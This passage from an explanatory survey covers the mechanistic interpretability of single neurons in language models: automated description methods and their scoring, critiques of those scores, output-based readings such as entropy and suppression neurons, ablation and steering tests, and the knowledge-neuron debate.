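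2. Give GPT-4 the description and some other excerpts, this time without the activations, and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token from 0 to 10.
3. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

The model that makes the predictions in step 2 is called the simulator. It gives a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and Bills and colleagues use the probability-weighted average as the simulated activation, which need not be a whole number. If the simulator gives 75% to "8" and 25% to "4", the simulated activation is 7. The idea is that a good description alone should let anyone work out where the neuron activates.

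Suppose the description is "planned events that don't take place" and the test excerpt is "The match was cancelled after rain". All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | The | match | was | cancelled | after | rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |

Writing a for the actual activations, s for the simulated ones, and ā and s̄ for their averages, the score is

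r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

Both rows average 2. The products of the deviations from that average add up to 50 (4 + 0 + 4 + 42 + 0 + 0), and the squared deviations add up to 62 and 48. The score is therefore 50 / √(62 × 48), or 0.92. If the description were "weather" and the simulator predicted 9 for "rain" and 0 for everything else, the score would be −0.28.

The word "cancelled" contributes 42 of the 50 points in the numerator, so the score depends mostly on the neuron's peaks. It does not depend on scale, so halving every simulated activation would still give 0.92. In practice, Bills and colleagues pooled the tokens of ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random. They included the random excerpts to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

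When one model is used to check another, the descriptions might help the simulator but mean little to people. Bills and colleagues tested for this and found that people also preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, according to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024).

Bills and colleagues defined a second score that takes the neuron's effect into account. They replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measure how far the model's next-token probabilities move. They then do the same with the neuron's average activation. If D is the average size of the move,

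ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

If the average activation moves the probabilities by 0.010 and the simulated activations move them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. Errors on tokens where the neuron hardly affects the output barely lower the score. But computing this score requires many extra runs of the model, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

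### Results on GPT-2 XL

The average score was 0.151. According to OpenAI's announcement of the same title, more than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting". The researchers also found some unusual neurons, including one for similes and one for breaks in a pattern. Scores fell in later layers and fell sharply when the model under study was larger. Human descriptions scored higher than GPT-4's. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description helped somewhat.

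Low scores could mean that GPT-4 described the neurons badly, or that the neurons have no short description. Two results that Atkinson and Feucht summarise suggest that the neurons are a large part of the problem. In one, Bills and colleagues looked for directions (combinations of neurons) in layer 10 that would score higher. Starting from a random direction, they repeatedly had GPT-4 describe it, then adjusted it to match the simulated activations more closely. The average score rose to 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's single neurons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the procedure tunes the directions to the score itself, but the gap is very large.

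The other result comes from *Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language With Language Models*, a 2023 paper on a similar method. It tested the method on artificial units that each responded to one known topic or style, and the method recovered the right description for 88% of them. With a restricted set of texts or a lot of added noise, it recovered about 67%. Atkinson and Feucht caution that the texts came from the same dataset as the known descriptions, which probably made the task easier. Still, even models from 2023 could usually describe a unit with one clear meaning.

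### High scores and wrong descriptions

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the best of these descriptions. They reported that about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, had a score of at least 0.8, and they sampled 300 of these. They then treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the description covers and on nothing else.

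A false positive is text that fits the description but doesn't activate the neuron. To look for these, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. A miss is text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the description. To find these, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered it. They checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% valid and removed the rest.

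Huang and colleagues used descriptions to predict when neurons activate. This swaps precision and recall relative to probing, which uses a neuron to predict a concept. Precision, the share of text fitting the description that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating text that fit the description, averaged 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones carry information. But about a third of the activations they predicted didn't occur, and they missed half of the actual activations.

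GPT-4 had described one neuron as responding to small or minor changes, but when Huang and colleagues swapped the adjectives for their opposites, so that a "negligible" impact became a "drastic" one, the neuron activated about as strongly. It seems to respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. GPT-4 had labelled another neuron "days of the week", but that neuron also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and it often failed to activate on days that didn't follow "on". In most cases, the text that the description missed was unrelated to it and had a coherent theme of its own, as expected of a polysemantic neuron.

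Descriptions with these failures can still score highly because of how Bills and colleagues chose their test excerpts. Suppose the neuron for planned events doesn't activate on "She cancelled her subscription", but the simulator predicts 8 for "cancelled". Adding this sentence to the test alongside the earlier one would lower the score from 0.92 to 0.60, but the test is unlikely to include it. If one excerpt in a thousand uses "cancelled" in this way, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues use a similar calculation to show that a description can have a precision of 0.5 and still be very likely to get a perfect score.

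They also report a correlation of −0.1 between a description's F1 and its original score. However, every neuron in the sample had scored at least 0.8, and correlations within such a narrow range are usually weak. The result shows that a description scoring 0.95 isn't more trustworthy than one scoring 0.85, but it doesn't show whether either is more trustworthy than one scoring 0.15.

The test of misses is also rather strict, since it counts any activation above zero. Bills and colleagues only claimed that a score of 0.8 meant that a description accounted for most of the neuron's behaviour at its strongest activations. Weak activations often have no clear theme, and some of the misses are probably of this kind. The false positives are harder to excuse. If a neuron labelled as responding to days of the week doesn't activate on "Thursday", that error matters to anyone who uses the label.

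### Whether described neurons affect the output

A correct description of what activates a neuron doesn't show whether the model uses that information. Huang and colleagues tested this with tasks that GPT-2 XL always gets right, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They ran the model on this prompt but replaced the activations of selected neurons with those from the same prompt about another country, such as France. If those neurons carry the location, the model should answer "Paris".

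Huang and colleagues wrote two tasks for each of six common concepts, including numbers, verbs and names of people. For each task, they ranked a layer's neurons by how well the concept described them, according to GPT-4. They then swapped the activations of the top few percent, then of more and more neurons, and counted how often the answer changed as predicted. Neurons chosen from GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as neurons chosen at random, except for numbers, where they did better. Even that advantage was small compared with that of a third method, which picked the neurons whose activations best distinguished the relevant words from the other words in the test. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this method, which is more than a thousand neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing one neuron changed the answer.

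The failure of single neurons is weak evidence against the descriptions. A neuron could be one of hundreds that carry a country's identity, and its description could be accurate even if changing that neuron alone doesn't turn "Ottawa" into "Paris". The comparison with random neurons is stronger evidence against them, because it concerns large groups. A researcher who searched the descriptions for "locations" and edited the neurons that came up would have done about as well by picking neurons at random. The third method had the advantage of using activations on the test prompts themselves, but it shows that there were useful neurons to find.

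### Every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, applied the same basic loop to all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and published the descriptions as a database. These are gated neurons, so each has one description for its positive activations and another for its negative ones. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron's highest activations involve the word "east", as in the eastern Sierra and the east coast, and its lowest occur in text about places in the Pacific Northwest.

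The largest improvement came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For one neuron in the last layer, the excerpts that activated it most included a legal notice in capitals, a bug report, and passages in Russian and Italian. Four of five candidate descriptions failed to identify the pattern, including one about technical information or official documentation that scored 0.01. The fifth listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" and scored 0.86.

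Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict activations directly from a description and a text, because scoring so many candidate descriptions with a large prompted model would have been too slow. They tested each candidate on 20 top excerpts and five random ones that had not been used to write it.

Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned a model to write better descriptions. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, wrote 50 candidates for each sign of 2,000 neurons, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model on the output of another model or of a procedure that takes more computation. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini would have needed about 150 attempts to match what the fine-tuned version achieved in 50. The fine-tuned version then wrote 25 candidates for each entry in the database. Choi and colleagues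 later trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the highest-scoring descriptions of 8,000 neurons, and it scored slightly higher than the model that wrote them.

The database cost about $16,000 for writing and $5,200 for scoring, which comes to 4.6 cents per neuron.

For comparison, one of the researchers described 100 neurons by hand. The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, and the automatic description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons. Since the scorer had been fine-tuned on automatic descriptions and might give their style higher scores, Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model without that training. The automatic descriptions then averaged 0.38 and the human ones 0.34, and the automatic description scored higher for 65 neurons.

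This is a good result, but the machine had 25 attempts at each neuron while the human had three on average, so it may be due more to the number of attempts than to the quality of each one. The drop from 0.61 to 0.38 for the same descriptions shows how much a score depends on the simulator. In *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) object that simulation scores rely on a second opaque model, so a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns instead of the quality of the description. For the same reason, the difference between 0.61 and the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL does not show that descriptions had become four times better.

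This work mainly addresses careless writing, one of the problems that Huang and colleagues raised. It does little about false positives, since only a fifth of the test excerpts are random and a random excerpt is unlikely to contain a near miss. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions may not cover weaker activations. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, and they recommend a score based on precision for applications such as steering.

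### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single description can't cover a neuron with several unrelated meanings unless it is very vague. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides a neuron's excerpts into groups before describing them. The method ranks excerpts by the neuron's average activation over the whole text and samples 1,000 from the top 1%. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro describes each group from its 20 highest-activating excerpts. OpenAI had listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly monosemantic, but this method gave it descriptions as different as quantities and indefinite articles.

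The procedure always produces five descriptions, even for a neuron with one meaning. Kopf and colleagues therefore measure how similar the five are. Their measure mostly matched the ratings that seven people gave for eight units.

A language model wrote ten texts to fit each description, and the test compared the neuron's activations on these with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The table gives the AUC for telling the two sets apart by activation, where guessing would score 0.5.

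| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the five from Kopf and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Average of the five | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Single description from Bills and colleagues | 0.64 | not available |

Kopf and colleagues emphasise the top row, but choosing the best of five descriptions after the test inflates the result. When ten texts are compared with 1,000, the AUC of a description unrelated to the neuron varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five such descriptions would average about 0.61. The best-of-five score for GPT-2 XL is well above that, but the score for Llama is only moderately above it. The average description for a Llama neuron did hardly better than guessing. Using more than five groups raised the best score and lowered the average, which would also happen if part of the gain came from extra attempts.

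*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) starts from the descriptions instead of the excerpts. GPT-4o first writes broad descriptions that include every plausible pattern. It then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in Python code comments", and a clustering step groups those with similar meanings. Finally, GPT-4o revises one description from each group up to five times. In each round, it is given the earlier versions with their simulation scores and writes eight new candidates, and the best one is kept.

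Liu and colleagues tested this on four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons per layer. Revision raised the average score by 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.46 to 0.52. They compared this with their own method without the revision step, so the results show that feedback helps. They offer only examples as evidence that the whole system beats that of Choi and colleagues.

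The number of meanings a system finds for a neuron is not a reliable measure of polysemanticity, because it depends on how finely the system splits its descriptions. Liu and colleagues count about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In one of their examples, the method of Choi and colleagues had described a neuron in layer 5 as responding to US cities that are home to universities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla. Liu and colleagues replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and the names of towns anywhere in the world. These describe one idea at three levels of generality, and the broadest, if accurate, would make the other two unnecessary.

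Both methods can reduce misses by giving a neuron's other meanings a description of their own, although they still work mostly from strong activations.

### Descriptions in a formal language

Huang and colleagues also criticized the ambiguity of descriptions written in English. More than 30% of the descriptions from Bills and colleagues contain the phrase "related to". A neuron described as responding to "pizza and related food items" might respond to Italian food, to toppings or to both. Likewise, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether a question mark counts. If a description has no definite meaning, nobody can show that it is wrong. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might work better.

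Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, designed a small language for this purpose, modelled on the search patterns that programmers call regular expressions. It has three basic elements:

- `[:symbol color:]` matches exactly that string.
- `[:lexeme color:]` matches forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- `[:field color:]` matches anything in the category, such as "red" or "blue".

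A description can join elements in sequence, offer alternatives with a vertical bar, mark an element as optional, or restrict a pattern to a context such as politics. The pattern `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]` describes a unit that activates on times followed by "p.m.". For the neuron that GPT-4 had labelled "days of the week", the description might be `[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])`. This pattern matches "on Facebook" but not "Thursday" at the start of a sentence, and each part is easy to test.

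Boggust and colleagues tested the language on features from sparse autoencoders, which tend to have clearer meanings than neurons. They compared it with two ways of prompting for descriptions in ordinary English. One marks the active tokens in 20 excerpts. The other, an older method based on Bills and colleagues, lists the activation of every token in five excerpts. The first three rows of the table are for GPT-2 Small, and the lengths are for features from both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

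| Measure | Formal language | English, 20 excerpts | English, 5 excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text written to fit the description activates the feature | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Description identifies activating text | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Description fits what the model writes when steered | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Median length in characters | 41 | 139 | 55 |
| Same description from different excerpts | 33.6% | 0% | 12.2% |

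Boggust and colleagues conclude that the formal descriptions are about as accurate as English ones, which seems fair for the first two rows. The third row shows a real weakness, since a gap of 0.15 across about 1,200 features is far too large to be chance. This may be because the formal language describes patterns in the input very exactly, while a looser English description is more likely to hint at what comes next.

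In one study, 24 AI experts read descriptions of features and, for each, wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one similar phrase that shouldn't. They did better with the formal description than with the English one for nine of twelve features. One feature activated on "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase often expresses anticipation, which led one participant to wrongly think that merely mentioning the phrase would not activate the feature. Formal descriptions did worse when they were too terse. Many people given only `[:field days of the week:]` wrote a single word, such as "Monday", but the feature activated much more strongly on days within full sentences.

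This result weakens one of Huang and colleagues' own reservations, that people would need special training to read formal descriptions. The participants managed with a short introduction and one example. A formal description can still be wrong, however. The model that writes it has to detect that "on" matters, which is possible only if the excerpts include days without "on".

### Scores that detect more kinds of error

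Better descriptions are of limited use if the score can't distinguish them from worse ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) brings 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework and applies two basic checks: whether the score drops when a description leaves out correct cases, and whether it drops when a description includes wrong ones. Several popular choices fail, including tests on a mixture of top and random excerpts, which Bills and colleagues and Choi and colleagues used, and the AUC, which Kopf and colleagues used. For example, if a neuron responds to all dogs and its description is "poodles", the AUC is close to 1 because every text about poodles activates the neuron, even though the description misses most of what the neuron responds to.

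No single number seems able to replace separate tests. *FADE* (2025) proposes four measures that together test whether text written to fit a description activates the unit, whether activating text fits the description, and whether changing the unit changes the output accordingly. Boggust and colleagues took several of their measures from it. *FADE* also confirms that methods that rely on simulation alone often produce incomplete or misleading descriptions, and that using stronger models to write the descriptions and giving them more excerpts both help. The models that wrote the descriptions in all of these studies, from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro, are old by now, so current models would probably notice more patterns.

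The part of the criticism about causal effect remains the least tested for neurons. Choi and colleagues, Kopf and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all judge their neuron descriptions by activations alone. But it may be unreasonable to expect a description of what activates a neuron to predict what the neuron does. In OpenAI's example, a neuron that activates on periods could help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and "periods" would be a correct description in both cases. *ADAG* (2026) accordingly uses separate prompts to describe the text that activates a neuron and the continuations that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

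## Reading a neuron from its effect on the output

A neuron affects the rest of the model only through its write-out vector, so that vector is the natural place to look for what the neuron does. Researchers can read the vector without running the model, or change the neuron's activation and see how the output changes.

### The direct reading from the weights

A language model's output matrix turns the final residual stream into logits. The matrix has one row for each vocabulary token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the rescaled residual stream. If W is the output matrix and w is a neuron's write-out vector, Ww lists how much one unit of the neuron's activation directly adds to each logit.

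Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the residual stream has three numbers, which are (2, 2, 1) without the neuron. The neuron's write-out vector is (1, −1, 0).

| Token | Row of the output matrix | Logit without the neuron | Effect per unit of activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | +1 |
| "sunglasses" | (0, 1, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| "the" | (1, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 |

Without the neuron, the probabilities are about 11%, 11% and 79%. At an activation of 1, the logits become 3, 1 and 4, and the probabilities become 26%, 4% and 71%. The neuron makes "umbrella" more likely and "sunglasses" less likely. If it is a gated neuron with an activation of −1, it does the reverse. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

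GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so researchers usually read only the top and bottom of the list ranked by the neuron's effect. But a random vector would also put some tokens at the top. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) apply this method to transcoder features and keep only tokens whose effect is an extreme outlier, with a cut-off of 4 standard deviations for GPT-2. If a random vector's effects followed a bell curve, one or two tokens would still pass that cut-off by chance. A dozen related tokens beyond it would be good evidence, but a top ten with no such outliers shouldn't count for much, even if the tokens seem to share a theme.

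This method measures only a neuron's direct effect on the logits. Later layers also use the neuron's output, and for a neuron in an early layer, this indirect effect may matter far more than the direct one. A neuron can therefore be important even if its list of tokens looks random.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, combined this reading with a search for neurons that appear in several independently trained models, which they reasoned were more likely to have a clear interpretation. They compared five versions of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights. For every neuron in the first version, they searched each of the other four for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

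With tens of thousands of candidates, even a meaningless neuron will have a fairly good match somewhere. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and subtracted the result:

excess correlation = average best match − average best match among mixed neurons

If a neuron's best matches average 0.75 and its best matches among the mixed neurons average 0.15, the excess is 0.60. They called a neuron universal if the excess was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) were universal. The share was about the same in Pythia 160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small.

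They take this low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. The models may still have learned the same things, because two models could represent the same feature with different combinations of neurons, which a search for matching pairs of neurons would miss.

The universal neurons were mostly easier to interpret. They were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of monosemantic neurons. The most common type activated on a particular word or part of a word. Some activated on tokens that begin with a certain letter, and 18 of the 26 letters had such a neuron. Others activated right after a token containing a comma, at certain positions in the text, or on places in Canada, Japan or Latin America.

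### Detecting and acting

All of these descriptions concern inputs. When Gurnee and colleagues turned to the write-out vectors, they found three common patterns in the list of logit effects:

- A prediction neuron raises a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and hardly affects the rest.
- A suppression neuron lowers such a set, for example all tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
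- A partition neuron splits the vocabulary, for example by raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering those that don't.

The shape of the list is enough to detect these patterns automatically. A few extreme values among thousands of small ones indicate a prediction or suppression neuron, and their sign indicates which. In all five versions of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, but suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern.

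Someone who reads only a suppression neuron's top-activating examples can get the sign of its effect backwards, because these neurons are far more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. A neuron that lowers the logits of years, for instance, tends to activate just before "1970", so its top excerpts would all lead up to a year and suggest the wrong label, "predicts years". Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons activate when a year is plausible but uncertain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons together produce a better-calibrated guess than any one of them could. This hypothesis is reasonable, but activation patterns and weights alone can't confirm it.

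Every neuron has a trigger and an effect, but often only one of them can be described briefly. A neuron for Canadian places has a clear trigger, but its effect may be a small change that only later layers use. A suppression neuron for years is easier to describe by its effect, because its trigger ("a year could come next") isn't a property of any particular word. Gurnee and colleagues compare this second type to motor neurons, which drive muscles.

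Some neurons act on other parts of the model instead of on tokens, and a list of the tokens they promote doesn't reveal this effect. Attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, often direct nearly all their attention to the first token of the text. What a typical head in GPT-2 Medium copies from that token is about 19 times smaller than what it copies from other tokens, so attending to the first token effectively switches the head off. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 that does this to a head in layer 5. When they deleted the neuron's positive contribution to the head's input, the head paid less attention to the first token and its output grew.

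### Neurons that regulate confidence

Training penalises large weights, so a neuron with large weights presumably does something useful enough to offset the penalty. One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium had the 15th largest weights in the model, yet its logit effects varied less from token to token than those of any other neuron. Judged by these direct effects, it seemed to do almost nothing, and it had no later layers to act through.

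The explanation is that the model rescales the residual stream just before the output matrix. In the three-token example, the third coordinate has no effect on any logit. Suppose a second neuron has the write-out vector (0, 0, 1) and an activation of 2.5. It changes the residual stream from (2, 2, 1) to (2, 2, 3.5), increasing its length from 3 to 4.5. If the model rescales every vector to a length of 3, it now multiplies each coordinate by two thirds. The logits fall from 2, 2 and 4 to 1.33, 1.33 and 2.67, so the probability of "the" drops from 79% to 65% and that of each other token rises from 11% to 17%. The ranking of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident.

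Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron, after the standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. When they fixed its activation at higher and higher values, the entropy rose sharply but the rank of the correct token hardly changed. Twenty random neurons had no comparable effect. But the comparison group excluded neurons with very large weights, so it is a weak control for a neuron with unusually large weights. They also caution that setting a neuron to chosen values doesn't prove that the model uses it this way. In some cases, raising the activation reduced entropy.

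Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied what such neurons do at their natural activations. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction error changed, then repeated the measurement with the rescaling factor held fixed. Fixing the factor made little difference for 100 random neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, in some cases removing most of it. This is strong evidence that these entropy neurons work through the rescaling.

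Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream have almost no influence on the logits, like the third coordinate in the example. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. They found such neurons in five model families, in models as large as LLaMA2 7B.

GPT-2 Small uses entropy neurons when text repeats, for example. When the same 100 tokens appear twice in a row, the model becomes very confident the second time. Stolfo and colleagues prevented one entropy neuron from rising above its average for the first pass, and the entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. This makes correct predictions slightly worse but limits the damage from confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly expected "Mes" to continue with "otherapy", and the neuron made it less confident in that prediction.

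Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which move the model's predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Those frequencies are a sensible fallback when the model has little other information. One neuron in Pythia 410M moves predictions towards the overall frequencies even though it suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The direct reading gets this neuron's effect on each token right, but interpreting that effect requires knowing what the model would have predicted without the neuron.

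### Ablation and steering as tests

Weights can suggest what a neuron does, but testing the suggestion requires changing the neuron. If a is the neuron's activation on some input, x is the residual stream and a′ is a replacement value, the change is

x′ = x + (a′ − a) · w

Zero ablation sets a′ to 0, mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over some reference text, and steering sets it to any value the experimenter chooses, such as double the normal activation.

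Zero and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on ordinary text and reaches 3 on a sentence about dark clouds. Zero ablation removes three units of the write-out vector, while mean ablation removes one. Later layers were trained with the other two units usually present, so removing them may disrupt the model in ways unrelated to clouds. Mean ablation is therefore usually better for measuring what a neuron contributes on a particular input. If the neuron is nearly always inactive, its average is close to zero and the choice makes little difference.

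A neuron's average activation isn't always a natural value, either. If the activation is 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the average of 5 never occurs. The average also depends on the reference text. Stolfo and colleagues sometimes replaced the activation with the average only when it was above average, which avoids raising an inactive neuron. Another option is to copy the activation from a similar prompt, as Huang and colleagues did when they swapped Canada for France.

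Any of these changes needs a control, because disturbing a strongly active neuron with a long write-out vector will usually affect the output. Random neurons alone are a poor comparison because many are close to inactive on a given prompt. Ablating them changes little, so almost any active neuron will seem important by comparison. The controls should come from the same layer and have write-out vectors of similar length and similar activations on the same prompts.

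Another problem with steering is that a strong enough push in any direction will change or ruin the text. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) control for this by choosing steering strengths so that the unit under study and two random units all shift the next-token probabilities by the same overall amount. If the text then moves towards the described concept only for the unit under study, the size of the shift can't be the reason.

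Negative results are harder to interpret because removing a neuron may have no visible effect if other neurons have the same function. Gurnee and colleagues found many near-duplicates among the universal neurons.

### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim based on such experiments is that a few neurons store a fact. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) studied how BERT fills in the blank in prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They had 27,738 facts of 34 kinds, with several differently worded prompts for each fact, and looked for the neurons responsible for the correct answer.

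Their method is a form of attribution called integrated gradients. For a neuron with activation a, they set it to 5% of a, then 10%, and so on up to 100%. At each of the 20 steps they calculated the gradient, meaning how fast the probability P of the correct answer changes as the activation changes:

score = a · (average of ∂P/∂a over the 20 steps)

Dai and colleagues kept neurons that scored at least a fifth of the maximum, then discarded those that reached this threshold on only a few of the prompts for a fact. This left about four neurons per fact, mostly in BERT's last layers. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. For comparison, they also selected neurons by the same procedure using activation alone as the score. Setting those neurons to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5%.

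These changes are relative, so a fall of 29% would take an answer's probability from 60% to about 43%, and the answer might well remain the model's first choice. The fall is also partly built into the method. Adding up the gradient from zero to a approximates the change in probability from raising the neuron from zero to a, so the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability, and the experiment confirms that it does. The result for neurons chosen by activation is more informative because it shows that a highly active neuron can have almost no influence on the answer.

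Dai and colleagues also edited facts. To change a city's country, for example, they subtracted the word vector of the old answer from the write-out vectors of the fact's neurons and added eight times the word vector of the new one. The new answer became BERT's first choice in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited the same number of random neurons. The edit may not have rewritten a stored fact, because BERT uses the same word vectors to score possible answers. Adding a large multiple of one to the write-out vector of any late neuron active on the prompt should promote that word, whatever the neuron normally does. Editing neurons that were equally active but had low attribution scores would have been a much better control.

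Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. They used sentences where BERT has to match a noun with either a singular word ("this" or "that") or a plural one ("these" or "those"). The search found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. It found the plural neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and never for the singular words. Setting this neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". These neurons were in the same late layers as those for facts, and the search singled them out about as sharply.

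If the method finds "knowledge" of grammar as readily as knowledge of capitals, it may not be finding facts in particular. Niu and colleagues give two reasons to think it isn't finding knowledge at all. First, the edits rarely changed the model's choice. Suppressing the neurons reduced the share of correct choices from 100% to 94.8% at worst. In an evaluation they cite, the same kind of edit on facts in two larger models succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the set of facts.

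Second, the effects followed word frequencies more closely than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, which can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but appears more often with plurals. It affected "sole" and "unique" too, although a neuron that represented the rule should have no effect on these words, since neither has to agree with its noun in number.

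Dai and colleagues' examples can be read in the same way. The texts that most activated the neurons for Ireland and Dublin all called Dublin the capital. Those that activated them least included one that called it an "iconic destination" and never used the word "capital". Dai and colleagues conclude that the neurons track the relation between the two places, but neurons that respond to the word "capital" near a country's name would behave the same way. Pairs of facts of the same kind also shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four neurons, compared with 0.09 for facts of different kinds, so some of the neurons seem to reflect the type of question more than the individual fact. Prompts that ask about the seat of Ireland's government would help distinguish the two readings.

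Niu and colleagues make a similar argument about ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a whole layer and almost always succeeds on the edited prompt. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still described Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit to make a lawyer, instead of a dentist, the person who treats a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The first failure could also mean that the model stores the two directions of a fact separately. Because ROME edits a whole layer, both results are only weak evidence about single neurons.

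The critique is convincing about the word "knowledge", but it is less damaging to the interpretation of neurons, because the plural neuron is a rather good example of an interpretable neuron. Its effect is clear and extends to new words, and the exceptions help us describe it more precisely as promoting words that tend to occur with plural nouns.

### Describing neurons by what they promote

Gur-Arieh and colleagues automatically describe units from their effects on the output. Their first method asks a language model to describe a unit from the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens of the direct reading. The second holds the unit at a high activation while the unit's own model processes 32 short random texts, and uses the tokens whose logits change most on average. It also captures effects that pass through later layers. Both methods take little compute because neither requires searching a large collection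 of text for strong activations.

The benefit of output-based descriptions is clearest for units whose triggers and effects differ. One feature activated mainly on text about business and competition, while its output concerned war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post on the same work, describes a feature that activates on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". The feature seems to help the model produce phrases such as "election year".

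To compare methods, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tests on each description. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. In the output test, they steered the model with the unit and with two random units, and a language model had to pick the resulting text that matched the description. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for 2,560 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

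| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Top-activating examples, one attempt | 85.6 | 36.9 |
| Top-activating examples, best of many attempts | 89.8 | 39.0 |
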